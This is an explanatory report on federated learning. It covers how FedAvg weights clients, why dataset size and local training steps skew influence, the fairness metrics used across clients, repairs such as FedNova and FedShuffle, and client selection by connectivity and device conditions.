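# Unequal influence in federated learning: how dataset size, poor connections and lost updates shape a shared model

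## How a shared model is trained from many devices, and what fairness means here

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many phones, or several hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own records and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages those changes into a new shared version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because typed messages and private photos are good training data that people have reason not to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in iOS 13. Others have proposed it for health records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

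Researchers call each participant a client, whether it is a phone or a hospital. Clients influence the shared model unequally because some hold more data, some run more training steps, and some lose their connection partway through an upload. The finished model also works better for some clients than for others. This difference is related to their unequal influence, but not in a simple way.

### One round of federated averaging

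Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the server samples clients from those that meet its eligibility requirements. A phone, for instance, might check in only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, the selected clients download the current parameters and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data, usually with stochastic gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, it calculates which change of parameters would lower the error and takes a small step in that direction. Fourth, each client uploads its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it downloaded, and the server averages the updates. For efficiency, the server may close the round once enough clients have reported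 and drop the rest. Fifth, the server adds the average to the shared model.

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, has three main settings: the fraction C of clients in each round, the number E of passes that a client makes over its data, and the batch size B. A client with $n_i$ examples therefore takes $E n_i / B$ local steps before sending its update. Taking many steps reduces communication, which is slow and uses a lot of a phone's resources, whereas computing on a small local dataset uses very few. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, with the images shuffled evenly among 100 clients, FedAvg reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, while a version with a single step per client per round needed 626.

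The intended objective is a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i F_i(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $x$ stands for the model's parameters, $F_i(x)$ for the average error on client $i$'s data, $n_i$ for the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total over all $N$ clients. With these weights, $F$ equals the average error over all the examples pooled together, so each client counts in proportion to how many examples it has. A designer could instead count clients equally by setting every $p_i$ to $1/N$.

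In a given round only some clients take part. Write $S_t$ for the set whose updates enter the average in round $t$, and $\Delta_i$ for client $i$'s update. The averaging step is then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} p_j}\, \Delta_i$$

The fraction in front of $\Delta_i$ is the client's aggregation weight. The original pseudocode summed over all clients with weights $n_i/n$, which no longer add up to one when some clients are absent. Current statements of the algorithm, such as the one in *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026), divide by the total weight of the clients present. They also allow the server to scale the whole step, which the formula above leaves out. Suppose three clients have 600, 300 and 100 examples. If all three report, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the largest is missing, the round goes ahead with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for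 the other two.

If every client took part and each took one step on its full dataset, the average would be a gradient step on $F$. With several local steps, this equality no longer holds, and training can minimise something other than the intended objective.

### Millions of phones, or a few hospitals

Federated learning covers two different settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small machines. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, that are almost always online and that the server can identify by name.

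The operator of a federation of ten hospitals can see that one of them has missed a week of rounds and call to ask why. This isn't possible with phones, because the server generally keeps no client identifiers and a phone that takes part at all will probably do so only once for a given model. At least 5% of the devices in a round can be expected to fail or drop out. Between 100,000 and ten million devices contribute to a typical model. If the model may later serve a population of ten billion devices, even ten million contributors are only one in a thousand.

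### Non-identical data

Unequal weights matter mostly because clients' data are rarely alike. One person often writes messages about football and another about chemotherapy appointments, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a geriatric ward. Statisticians call such data non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. This report uses the simpler term "non-identical".

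A very small model shows what follows. Suppose two hospitals train a model that consists of one number $x$, the predicted length of a patient's stay in days, with squared error as the loss. Hospital A has 900 records with an average stay of 4 days. Hospital B has 100 records with an average of 14. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$F(x) = 0.9\,(x-4)^2 + 0.1\,(x-14)^2$$

and its minimum lies at $x = 5$. The prediction is one day off for the average patient at A and nine days off at B. No update went missing and every record counted once. With equal weights for the two hospitals the minimum would lie at 9, five days off for both. And had both hospitals averaged 4 days, the weights would have made no difference at all. A large weight pulls the model towards a client only in so far as that client's data differ from everyone else's.

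Non-identical data can also slow training. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 digit images by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedAvg needed 229 rounds on this split, compared with 20 on shuffled data with the same settings. But uneven data sped up training when they trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client. The natural, very uneven split took 41 rounds, compared with 192 for a balanced, shuffled one. They conjecture that the few roles with many lines made long local training worthwhile. All of these figures count rounds until *overall* accuracy reaches a target, so they don't measure how well the model served any particular client.

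### Measuring how evenly a model serves its clients

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) defined fairness in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, and much later work uses their definition. Of two models trained for the same federation, the fairer one has more uniform accuracy across clients, with each client testing the model on its own held-out data. This client-level fairness does not require identical accuracy, which would make little sense when some clients' data are harder to predict.

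The usual measure of uniformity is the variance of client accuracies, which *FeDABoost* (2025) spells out as

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \bar a)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy on client $i$'s test data and $\bar a$ the mean over clients. Lower variance counts as fairer. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, likewise judge their method by it. Many papers add the average accuracy among the worst-served 10% of clients and among the best-served 10%. Here are three invented models for the same ten clients, listed in the same order each time, so that each 10% is a single client:

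| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client accuracies (%) | 95, 94, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 72, 60, 44 | 86, 85, 84, 82, 81, 80, 79, 77, 75, 71 | 72, 72, 71, 71, 70, 70, 70, 69, 69, 66 |
| Mean | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Variance | 251.4 | 19.8 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 15.9 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Worst 10% | 44 | 71 | 66 |
| Best 10% | 95 | 86 | 72 |

Models A and B have the same mean, but they differ in variance and in the worst 10%. The best-served client scores nine points lower under B than under A, while the worst-served client scores 27 points higher. Model C has by far the lowest variance, so it is the fairest of the three by the definition above. Yet every client, including the worst-served, does worse under C than under B.

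*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this pattern "levelling down" and argues that many fairness measures in machine learning encourage it because they assess only how performance is distributed.

*Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021) reports a milder case in federated learning, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, split among 100 clients. A method that gives extra weight to clients with high error lowered the variance in accuracy across clients, but accuracy for the best-served clients fell from 69.28% to 63.60% and the mean fell from 46.85% to 45.25%. The paper's own method reached almost the same variance with a mean of 50.42%. Two models with similar variance can therefore differ by about five points in average accuracy. Li and colleagues were aware of this problem and state their goal as more uniform accuracy at the same or a similar average.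 Variance is of little use for judging fairness unless it is reported with the mean and the accuracy of the worst-served 10% of clients.

With ordinary weights, accuracy can vary widely between clients. On data from a network of vehicle sensors, Li and colleagues found an average accuracy of 87.3%, but 43.0% for the worst tenth of clients and 95.7% for the best tenth. On tweets, with one account per client, the average was 65.1%, with 15.9% for the worst tenth and 100% for the best. The overall averages are taken over data points, which gives more weight to clients with more data, but the pattern was similar when they averaged over clients.

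Some of the spread in such figures is probably noise. If a model were right exactly 80% of the time for every client, and each client had only ten test examples, chance alone would produce a variance of about 160 in the units of the table above, far more than Model B shows. This noise affects comparisons between two methods on the same clients less than it affects the raw numbers.

### Three ideas of fairness that can conflict

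Researchers in this field use "fairness" to mean several things, one of which is even accuracy across clients. Another is reward in proportion to contribution: a client that brings more or better data should receive a better model or more money. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) argue in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* that if every client gets the same model regardless of contribution, those with good data may leave because they feel that others are free-riding.

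The force of that argument depends on why a client contributes little. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) gives the example of three hospitals that train a model to classify brain tumours. If Hospital A has poor scans because it gets less funding for equipment, the hospital network may well want a model that performs about equally at all three. If A had the same funding but chose to spend less of it on imaging, the network may prefer a model that works best for the other two. The updates that reach the server could be much the same in both cases, so an averaging rule that uses only the updates cannot settle the question. Carey and Wu decline to rank the two ideas of fairness and leave the choice to whoever runs the federation.

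A third meaning of fairness, from the wider machine learning literature, is equal treatment of demographic groups, such as women and men or people of different ethnic origin. A model can be equally accurate for every client and still treat these groups very unequally. Suppose two hospitals each see 75% majority and 25% minority patients, and the model is right for 90% of majority patients and 50% of minority patients. Accuracy at each hospital is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, so the variance across clients is zero, but the gap between the two groups is 40 percentage points. *FairFed* (2021) treats group fairness and uniform accuracy across clients as separate goals, with a parameter that sets how far the aggregation weights serve each.

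### "Fairness for whom?"

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) is a critical review based on 121 annotated papers on fairness and bias in the field. Its main criticism is that existing definitions treat fairness as a property of a server and its clients and overlook the people behind them. When the client is a hospital or a bank, for example, a bad model harms patients or customers, but the fairness formula doesn't include them.

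The review most harshly criticizes reward by contribution, which it counts as the subject of 26 of the 121 papers in one place and almost a third in another. It argues that these schemes protect the system from free riders and present this as fairness. A client with unusual data or few resources can look like a low contributor and be deliberately given a worse model. This criticism seems right for a clinic with rare cases and a slow connection. It is less persuasive for competing companies of similar size, and the review accepts that reward by contribution may be reasonable where participants have equal power.

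Their criticism of how researchers test fairness bears most directly on unequal influence. Most of the papers take a standard dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10 and split it among artificial clients, and fewer than 10% evaluate their method on data from their stated domain of interest. The artificial clients generally differ only in their data and have the same computing power and connection. Such an experiment can show what happens to a client with rare digits, but not to one that also has a bad connection.

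Taik and colleagues also object that most remedies act at one stage, usually client selection or averaging, and that few papers consider how several ideas of fairness interact in one system. Only about 8% of the papers deal with who gets to participate at all. The share across all existing research is probably higher, because the search required "fair" or "bias" together with "federated learning", and an engineering paper on slow clients may use neither "fair" nor "bias". The reviewers also acknowledge that annotating the papers involved judgement.

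### Where influence becomes unequal

An update passes four points on its way into the shared model, and a client can lose or gain influence at each.

The first is eligibility. Shi and colleagues note that many selection schemes set thresholds for bandwidth or transmission speed, so a client with a consistently poor connection may never be selected. Even mild conditions, such as requiring a phone to be plugged in, can favour some kinds of data over others. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that speakers of American and British English probably plug in their phones at different times of day, but left the issue outside their scope.

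Each client then trains the model on its own data. With five passes and a batch size of ten, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps in a round, while a client with 100 examples takes 50. The client with more data therefore usually moves its model further from the starting point, even before the server weights the updates.

The client must then send its update to the server. If a phone loses its connection, runs low on battery or finishes after the server has closed the round, its work is wasted.

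In the last of the four stages, the server averages the updates, multiplying each by its aggregation weight $p_i$. This weight appears only at this stage and applies only to updates that have arrived, so a client with a nominal weight of 0.1 whose updates never arrive has an effective weight of zero.

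## How more data turns into more influence

In FedAvg, a client with ten times as much data usually gets ten times the aggregation weight, but its influence is closer to a hundred times as large because dataset size counts twice. The server multiplies each update by its weight $p_i$, and clients with more data already send larger updates because they take more local steps, $\tau_i = E n_i / B$. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the objective that training minimises as a result.

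### Why dataset size counts twice

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each local step. If $\eta$ is small, the client's model hardly moves during one round, so its steps all point in nearly the same direction and add up:

$$\Delta_i \approx -\eta\,\tau_i\,\nabla F_i(x)$$

Here $\nabla F_i(x)$ is the gradient of client $i$'s loss at the shared model. The server's average is then

$$\sum_i p_i \Delta_i \approx -\eta \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_i w_i \nabla F_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i \tau_i}{\sum_j p_j \tau_j}$$

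This is a gradient step on the surrogate objective $\tilde F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x)$ rather than the intended objective $F$, where $w_i$ is client $i$'s effective weight. When all clients make the same number of passes with the same batch size, $p_i$ and $\tau_i$ are both proportional to $n_i$, so $w_i = n_i^2 / \sum_j n_j^2$.

Three clients with 900, 90 and 10 examples have intended shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. Their effective shares are about 99.0%, 0.99% and 0.012%, so the smallest client has lost nearly 99% of its intended influence. Suppose the model is a single number $x$ with loss $(x - e_i)^2/2$, where the best value $e_i$ is 0 for the largest client and 10 for the other two. The intended objective has its minimum at 1.0, but FedAvg settles at about 0.10. If the three clients had equal effective shares, it would settle at about 6.67.

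For these simple losses, the result becomes exact as the learning rate approaches zero, provided that clients compute gradients without sampling noise and all take part in every round. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks, training converges to a stationary point of $\tilde F$, where its gradient is zero, under standard assumptions about smoothness, noise and how much clients differ.

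The squared weights overstate the problem at larger learning rates. In the one-number example, the general solution in Wang and colleagues gives weights proportional to $p_i\,[1 - (1-\eta)^{\tau_i}]$. With a batch size of ten and a single pass, the clients take 90, 9 and 1 steps, and at $\eta = 0.05$ the model settles at about 0.37. With five passes it settles at about 0.85, close to the intended 1.0, because the largest client reaches its own optimum early in the round and its extra steps have no effect, while the small clients keep moving toward theirs.

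Long local training can do harm when the clients' losses don't all curve equally steeply, as the example assumes they do. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) analyses clients whose losses differ in curvature as well as in their best values, and such differences move the point at which training settles. Suppose two clients have equal weights and take equally many steps, their best values are 0 and 10, and the second client's loss curves four times as steeply. The average loss is lowest at 8, but if both clients train all the way to their own optimum, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5.

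Local momentum further reduces small clients' influence. It makes a client's steps larger as the round goes on, so a client that takes only one step gets no benefit. For a momentum factor of 0.9 and small steps, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the smallest client an effective weight of 0.0014%, about a ninth of its value without momentum.

A device can also take more steps because its hardware is faster. If the server gives every device the same amount of time to train, $\tau_i$ is the number of steps device $i$ completes in that time, so a faster phone gets a larger effective weight than a slower one with the same data.

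### An error that more training does not remove

More rounds bring the model closer to the surrogate optimum, which is the wrong place. Wang and colleagues bound how far training can remain from a stationary point of the true objective:

$$\min_t \|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; (\text{a term that vanishes with training}) \;+\; 2\,\chi^2 \kappa^2, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - w_i)^2}{w_i}$$

The constant $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree, and $\chi^2$ measures the mismatch between intended and effective weights. Their product is zero if the clients' losses are identical or if all clients take the same number of steps. Otherwise, the error has a floor that neither more rounds nor a smaller learning rate removes. The paper constructs a case in which the error stays at that order of magnitude, so the floor is not just the result of a loose bound.

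For the clients with 900, 90 and 10 examples, $\chi^2$ is about 1.45, and 0.80 of that comes from the smallest client, which holds 1% of the data. Because $\chi^2$ divides by $w_i$, it is very sensitive to clients with almost no weight in the objective.

One partial remedy is FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises each client for moving away from the shared model. The penalty limits how far a client's model can move over many steps, which brings the effective weights closer to the intended ones but also slows training. At the extreme setting where the weights become exactly right, a client's whole round has about as much effect as a single step.

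### Two repairs: shorter updates or smaller steps

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, called FedNova, in which the server divides each update by the number of steps behind it before averaging:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_i p_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\tau_i}$$

The sum in front keeps the overall step about as long as in FedAvg. In the three-client example with one pass, FedNova multiplies the largest client's update by 0.91, the middle one's by 9.1 and the smallest one's by 82, and also applies the usual weights.

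The FedNova experiments used CIFAR-10, split very unevenly among 16 clients, and ran for 100 rounds with three random seeds. In one setting, each client made two passes over its data per round, which took between 16 and 408 steps depending on the client. In a second setting, each client's number of passes varied at random between two and five.

| Passes per round | Local training method | FedAvg accuracy (%) | FedNova accuracy (%) |
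|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 60.68 | 66.31 |
| 2 | With momentum | 65.26 | 73.32 |
| 2 | With FedProx penalty | 60.44 | 69.92 |
| 2 to 5 | Plain | 64.22 | 73.22 |
| 2 to 5 | With momentum | 70.44 | 77.07 |
| 2 to 5 | With FedProx penalty | 63.74 | 73.41 |
| 2 to 5 | With variance reduction | 74.72 | 74.72 |

The gains are mostly between 6 and 10 points. They disappear in the last row, where clients correct every local step using information about the other clients' gradients, which takes twice as much communication. These accuracies are all for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so they don't measure how much the smallest clients gained.

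*FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) makes the correction earlier, on the client. Each client divides its learning rate by $n_i$. A client with 900 examples takes 90 times as many steps as one with ten, but each step is a ninetieth as long. The server can then use the intended weights without counting dataset size twice. The paper's analysis allows larger local steps than FedNova's. The method relies on clients finishing their planned work. If a phone runs out of time halfway through a pass, its steps no longer add up to the right length, and the server has to rescale the update.

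Horvath and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, with 16 clients per round for 1,000 rounds. They also included two versions of FedAvg in which all clients in a round take the same number of steps, set either by the client with the least data or by the average.

| Method | Shakespeare, plain (%) | Shakespeare, momentum (%) | CIFAR-100, plain (%) | CIFAR-100, momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
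| FedAvg, minimum steps | 35.79 | 51.13 | 48.49 | 63.62 |
| FedAvg, average steps | 36.95 | 55.38 | 49.24 | 64.75 |
| FedAvg | 48.61 | 64.64 | 50.29 | 63.04 |
| FedNova | 43.29 | 61.65 | 50.63 | 62.83 |
| FedShuffle | 59.57 | 67.63 | 51.07 | 64.52 |

On Shakespeare, where some roles have far more lines than others, FedNova scored about five points below uncorrected FedAvg without momentum and three points below with it. So correcting the objective doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. FedNova's guarantee concerns where training eventually converges and implies little about accuracy after 1,000 rounds, when the bias may be gone while other errors are larger. One plausible cause is that FedNova enlarges the noisiest updates, which come from clients with few lines. The two equal-step versions did worst on this task, which fits McMahan and colleagues' conjecture that long training on the few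 big roles makes Shakespeare easy for FedAvg.

The CIFAR-100 results are close together, probably because there was little imbalance to correct. Every client had the same number of images, and the number of passes changed at random from round to round, so no client consistently took more steps than the others.

Dividing updates by step counts has since become a standard component of federated learning methods. Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, use it in a method that lets each client stop training when another pass over its data is no longer worthwhile. Where the number of passes varied, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 4 to 8 points higher than with tuned FedAvg. They then reran training with the same numbers of passes in each round but assigned them to clients at random, and found no detectable difference. With normalised updates,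 it apparently mattered little which client trained for longer, though the total amount of training per round did matter.

### A smaller bias that favours small clients

Horvath and colleagues point out that rescaling the participating clients' weights to sum to one introduces another bias. TensorFlow Federated, a widely used software library, does this rescaling by default.

Their example has three clients with 1, 2 and 3 data points, of which the server picks two at random each round. The smallest client is in two of the three possible pairs. Paired with the client that has 2 points, it gets a weight of 1/3, and paired with the one that has 3, it gets 1/4. Its average weight over all rounds, including those it misses, is therefore

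$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + 0\right) = \frac{7}{36}$$

The same calculation gives 16/45 and 9/20 for the other two. The three clients get 19.4%, 35.6% and 45.0%, instead of the intended 16.7%, 33.3% and 50.0%. Small clients gain because their weight rises sharply in rounds when a large client is absent. With only one client per round, the weight is always 1, so dataset size has no effect on the aggregation weights. With hundreds of clients per round, the total weight varies much less, so the bias should usually be small.

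It doesn't cancel the double counting. If the three clients also take steps in proportion to their data, their effective shares are about 8.6%, 31.5% and 59.9%, so the largest client is still well above its intended half.

Horvath and colleagues correct this bias by dividing each client's intended weight by its probability of selection, without rescaling the weights to sum to one. Each client then contributes its intended share on average, at the price of a total step that varies between rounds. In the example, the weights sum to anything from 0.75 to 1.25. (The same principle can correct for unequal participation rates, if the server knows them.)

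Another option is to select clients with probability proportional to their dataset size and average the updates equally. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) lists this as one of the two usual baselines, alongside selecting every client with the same probability. A server that both selected and weighted clients by size would again count size twice, even if every client took the same number of local steps.

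### Equal weight per example or equal weight per client

In their original papers, FedNova and FedShuffle restore an objective in which every example counts equally. This has a clear statistical justification when clients' data are alike. Suppose the three clients with 900, 90 and 10 examples are all estimating the same average. Weighting by size makes full use of the 1,000 examples. Weighting clients equally gives an estimate as noisy as one from only about 80 examples, because a third of the weight goes to the client with ten. FedAvg's squared weights do surprisingly well. They give an estimate as precise as one from about 917 examples, so double counting does almost no harm when clients are alike.

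*FedVG* (2026) accepts weighting similar clients by dataset size because larger datasets usually produce more reliable local models, but notes that this may not hold when clients' data differ. The choice of weights also affects how much each person's data counts. If all clients have equal weight, each record at the ten-record clinic has 90 times the weight of a record at the 900-record hospital. For a medical model, that may be hard to justify to the hospital's patients. Equal weights seem more natural for a phone keyboard, since weighting by size lets people who type a lot decide how the keyboard works for everyone else.

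In practice, much of the research on equal weighting changes only the aggregation weights and leaves the steps alone. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (2026) describes uniform weights as giving each client equal influence, but in a setting where every client takes the same number of steps, and it adds that unequal local work needs its own analysis. The small-step formula shows how much this matters for the three example clients:

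| Aggregation weights | Local steps | Effective shares (%) | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size | Whole passes | 99.0, 0.99, 0.012 | 0.10 |
| By size | Equal, or normalised | 90, 9, 1 | 1.0 |
| Equal | Whole passes | 90, 9, 1 | 1.0 |
| Equal | Equal, or normalised | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 6.67 |

Equal aggregation weights with whole passes therefore produce roughly the per-example objective that FedAvg was supposed to have in the first place.

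This changes how to read *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?* (Michieli and Ozay, 2021). Its method, FairAvg, gives every client in a round the same aggregation weight, but each client still makes 20 passes over its data. The table gives final accuracy with FedAvg and then FairAvg for different numbers of clients per round.

| Dataset | 2 clients (%) | 5 clients (%) | 10 clients (%) |
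|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 75.9 / 76.4 | 70.4 / 78.7 | 70.6 / 78.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 85.1 / 86.5 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 92.6 / 92.8 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 66.2 / 70.9 | 77.0 / 77.6 | 82.3 / 81.5 |
| Sent140 (tweets) | 63.3 / 63.6 | 67.2 / 67.5 | 69.5 / 69.3 |
| Shakespeare | 36.1 / 36.1 | 41.1 / 40.5 | 42.4 / 42.1 |

FairAvg did better in ten of the fifteen comparisons, though often by less than a point. Its largest gains, about eight points, came on synthetic data with extremely unequal client sizes. Michieli and Ozay find that it helps most when each client has only a few of the classes, because a large client can then pull the model towards the classes it holds. However, their accuracies are for the model as a whole and don't show whether a user with little data is better or worse off, so the question in their title remains largely unanswered.

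Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, found the same effect while testing UPGrad, an averaging rule designed so that, to a first approximation, the shared step raises no client's loss. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, UPGrad improved accuracy by 0.78 points over size-weighted averaging. Uniform weights, which ignore any conflict between clients, matched that gain. UPGrad had itself shifted about 14.5% of the total weight towards smaller clients. Each client made one full pass over its data per round, so size-weighted averaging counted dataset size twice, and uniform weights probably helped by removing one of those counts.

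### Four hospitals predicting seizures

*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (Baykara, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of the different weightings. It treats four public collections of brain recordings as four hospitals. The model takes two seconds of signal from one channel and predicts whether the patient is within an hour of a seizure. CHB-MIT, a paediatric collection, supplies about 77% of the examples. The other three are Siena (adults), NCH (mainly children in sleep studies) and Helsinki (newborns).

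Baykara and colleagues compared averaging by dataset size, averaging equally, and their own method, Random Subset Aggregation. In their method, each hospital trains on a random 10,000 of its examples per round and the server averages the results equally. Only this method equalises the hospitals' training steps as well as their weights. They also trained a centralised model on all the data together. The last row of the table averages the four accuracies above it.

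| Hospital | By size (%) | Equal weights (%) | Equal subsets (%) | Centralised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 89.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Siena | 58.9 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| NCH | 50.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Helsinki | 50.8 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 91.9 |
| Mean | 62.3 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 79.2 |

With size weighting, the model did little better than chance at Helsinki and NCH. Yet its accuracy on the pooled test examples was 80.8%, slightly above the equal-subset model's 80.0%, because most of those examples come from CHB-MIT. Switching to equal aggregation weights helped the small hospitals only a little, as expected if most training steps still took place at CHB-MIT. By the small-step formula, CHB-MIT's effective share would be about 97% with size weighting and 77% with equal weights.

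But I don't think unequal weights are the whole explanation. The centralised model also gives CHB-MIT 77% of the weight, yet it reached 91.9% accuracy at Helsinki. Accuracy there also fell from 81.7% to 69.8% when the hospitals trained on equal subsets of 40,000 examples instead of 10,000, although all four still counted equally. Much of the damage probably comes from long local training on very different data. A full pass over CHB-MIT involves about 2.2 million training examples, which may change its model too much for a simple average with the others to work.

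The study also shows that dataset size can be arbitrary. Helsinki has the fewest examples but 79 of the 129 patients and 460 of the 707 seizures. Baykara and colleagues cut the recordings into windows that overlapped by up to 95% at CHB-MIT, to balance the two classes. A different overlap would have given the hospitals different weights with the same patients.

### Noisy updates and unreliable sizes

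The main objection to equal weighting is that it gives poor updates too much influence. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026) argue in *CoRe-Fed* that noisy or misaligned updates then affect the shared model as much as good ones. *Federated Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) notes that equal weights offer no protection against outliers or extreme updates. The calculation with 80 effective examples supports this objection for clients with very little data.

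Size weighting offers little protection either, since a large client can have bad data. It also relies on clients to report their own dataset sizes, as *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) points out, so a client could gain influence by overstating its size. Equal weighting at least doesn't need these reports. Under either rule, capping the length of each update can contain extreme ones.

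Mukhtiar and colleagues instead give more weight to clients that have rarely participated and to those whose internal representation of the data resembles the shared one. Weighting by resemblance is risky for the clients that equal weighting is supposed to help. A clinic with rare cases may look misaligned because its patients are unlike everyone else's, and a similarity score can't distinguish that difference from noise.

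The server can also compromise between the two rules by weighting clients in proportion to a power of their dataset size, where a power of 0 gives equal weights and 1 gives weighting by size. *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (2023) let the training process adjust this power on a synthetic classification task. The power started at 0, rose quickly, so that large clients counted for more, and later fell back towards 0. The resulting model had a lower final loss than either fixed rule produced. Perhaps large, reliable updates are most useful early on, when clients still broadly agree on the direction, but one synthetic task is not much evidence for a general schedule.

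## How connection-speed requirements exclude devices before training starts

Aggregation weights and step counts matter only for clients that take part, and servers usually screen clients before inviting them. Upload time is the main reason to screen by connection speed. A 50-megabyte update is 400 megabits, so it takes 200 seconds to upload at 2 Mbit/s and 50 seconds at 8 Mbit/s. If the server waits for every client, a single phone at 2 Mbit/s delays a round of 8 Mbit/s phones by 150 seconds. A delay of that length in each of 1,000 rounds adds up to about 42 hours.

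Even a minority of slow phones can cause this delay. If 24% of clients upload at less than 2 Mbit/s, a random group of ten has about a 6% chance of including no slow clients. For a group of 50, the chance is about one in a million. A minimum speed requirement removes the delay immediately, and OpenMined, an open-source project for privacy-preserving machine learning, set its default minimum at 2 Mbit/s.

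### Charging, idle and on wi-fi

Phones have to meet other conditions too. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google trained its keyboard's query suggestions. Phones had to be idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network, so most of those that qualified were charging overnight. They also needed at least 2 GB of memory and a fairly recent version of Android, which excluded some old or cheap phones however good their connection was. Google meant to train only on users in the United States and Canada, but the system checked the phone's language setting, so it also let in many phones in India and elsewhere that default to US English.

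LinkedIn's example in *FLINT* (2023) requires wi-fi, a battery level of at least 80% and a recent operating system, so only some users are eligible. *Mayfly* (2024), a system for collecting private statistics from phones, always requires a network connection and 30% battery, but its other conditions can be relaxed. *Mayfly* describes requiring a phone to be idle, charging and on wi-fi as particularly conservative, and attributes these conditions to the heavy demands of the machine-learning software. Lighter computation could therefore allow more devices to take part.

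*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses activity records from 1,000 phones and counts a phone as available when it is charging and on wi-fi. Of these phones, 213 were available less than 5% of the time, or under 72 minutes a day on average, and more than 60% were available less than half the time. The 213 phones can still qualify for training, but a server will rarely find them ready.

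### FedCS: choosing whoever can finish in time

A server can also set a deadline for each round and select clients that are likely to finish in time. *Client Selection for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Resources in Mobile Edge* (Nishio and Yonetani, 2018) introduced FedCS, the best-known method of this type. The server first asks a random group of clients about their connection, their computing power and how much relevant data they hold. It then predicts how long each client would need and repeatedly adds the one that would lengthen the round least, until no other client fits before the deadline. The chosen clients train in parallel but upload one at a time because they share limited radio bandwidth.

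FedCS has no explicit minimum speed, but the deadline creates one. In the paper's timing formulas, a client that takes part alone can finish only if

$$\frac{2M}{r} + c \le T$$

where $M$ is the size of the model, $r$ the client's speed, $c$ its training time and $T$ the length of the round. The factor of 2 is there because the client has to download the model and then upload its own version. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the model was 18.3 megabytes and the standard round lasted three minutes. Even a client that trains in five seconds then needs about 1.7 Mbit/s. The mean speed among the 1,000 simulated clients was 1.4 Mbit/s, so by these formulas a client with an average connection could never take part.

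Clients with more data are also more likely to miss the deadline. Each client made five passes over its images, so a phone that processes 25 images per second needs 20 seconds if it holds 100 images and 200 seconds if it holds 1,000. With 1,000 images, it misses a three-minute deadline however fast its connection is. This works against the advantage that clients with large datasets have in ordinary averaging.

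Nishio and Yonetani compared FedCS with a baseline that selects clients at random and discards updates that arrive after the deadline. FedCS fitted an average of 7.7 clients into each three-minute round, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. On shuffled CIFAR-10 data, it reached 75% accuracy after 133 minutes, while the baseline took 209. When each client held only two of the ten categories, with five-minute rounds, final accuracy was 54% for FedCS and 31% for the baseline. Accuracy also depended on the deadline. On the shuffled data, final accuracy was 79% with three-minute rounds and 50% with one-minute rounds.

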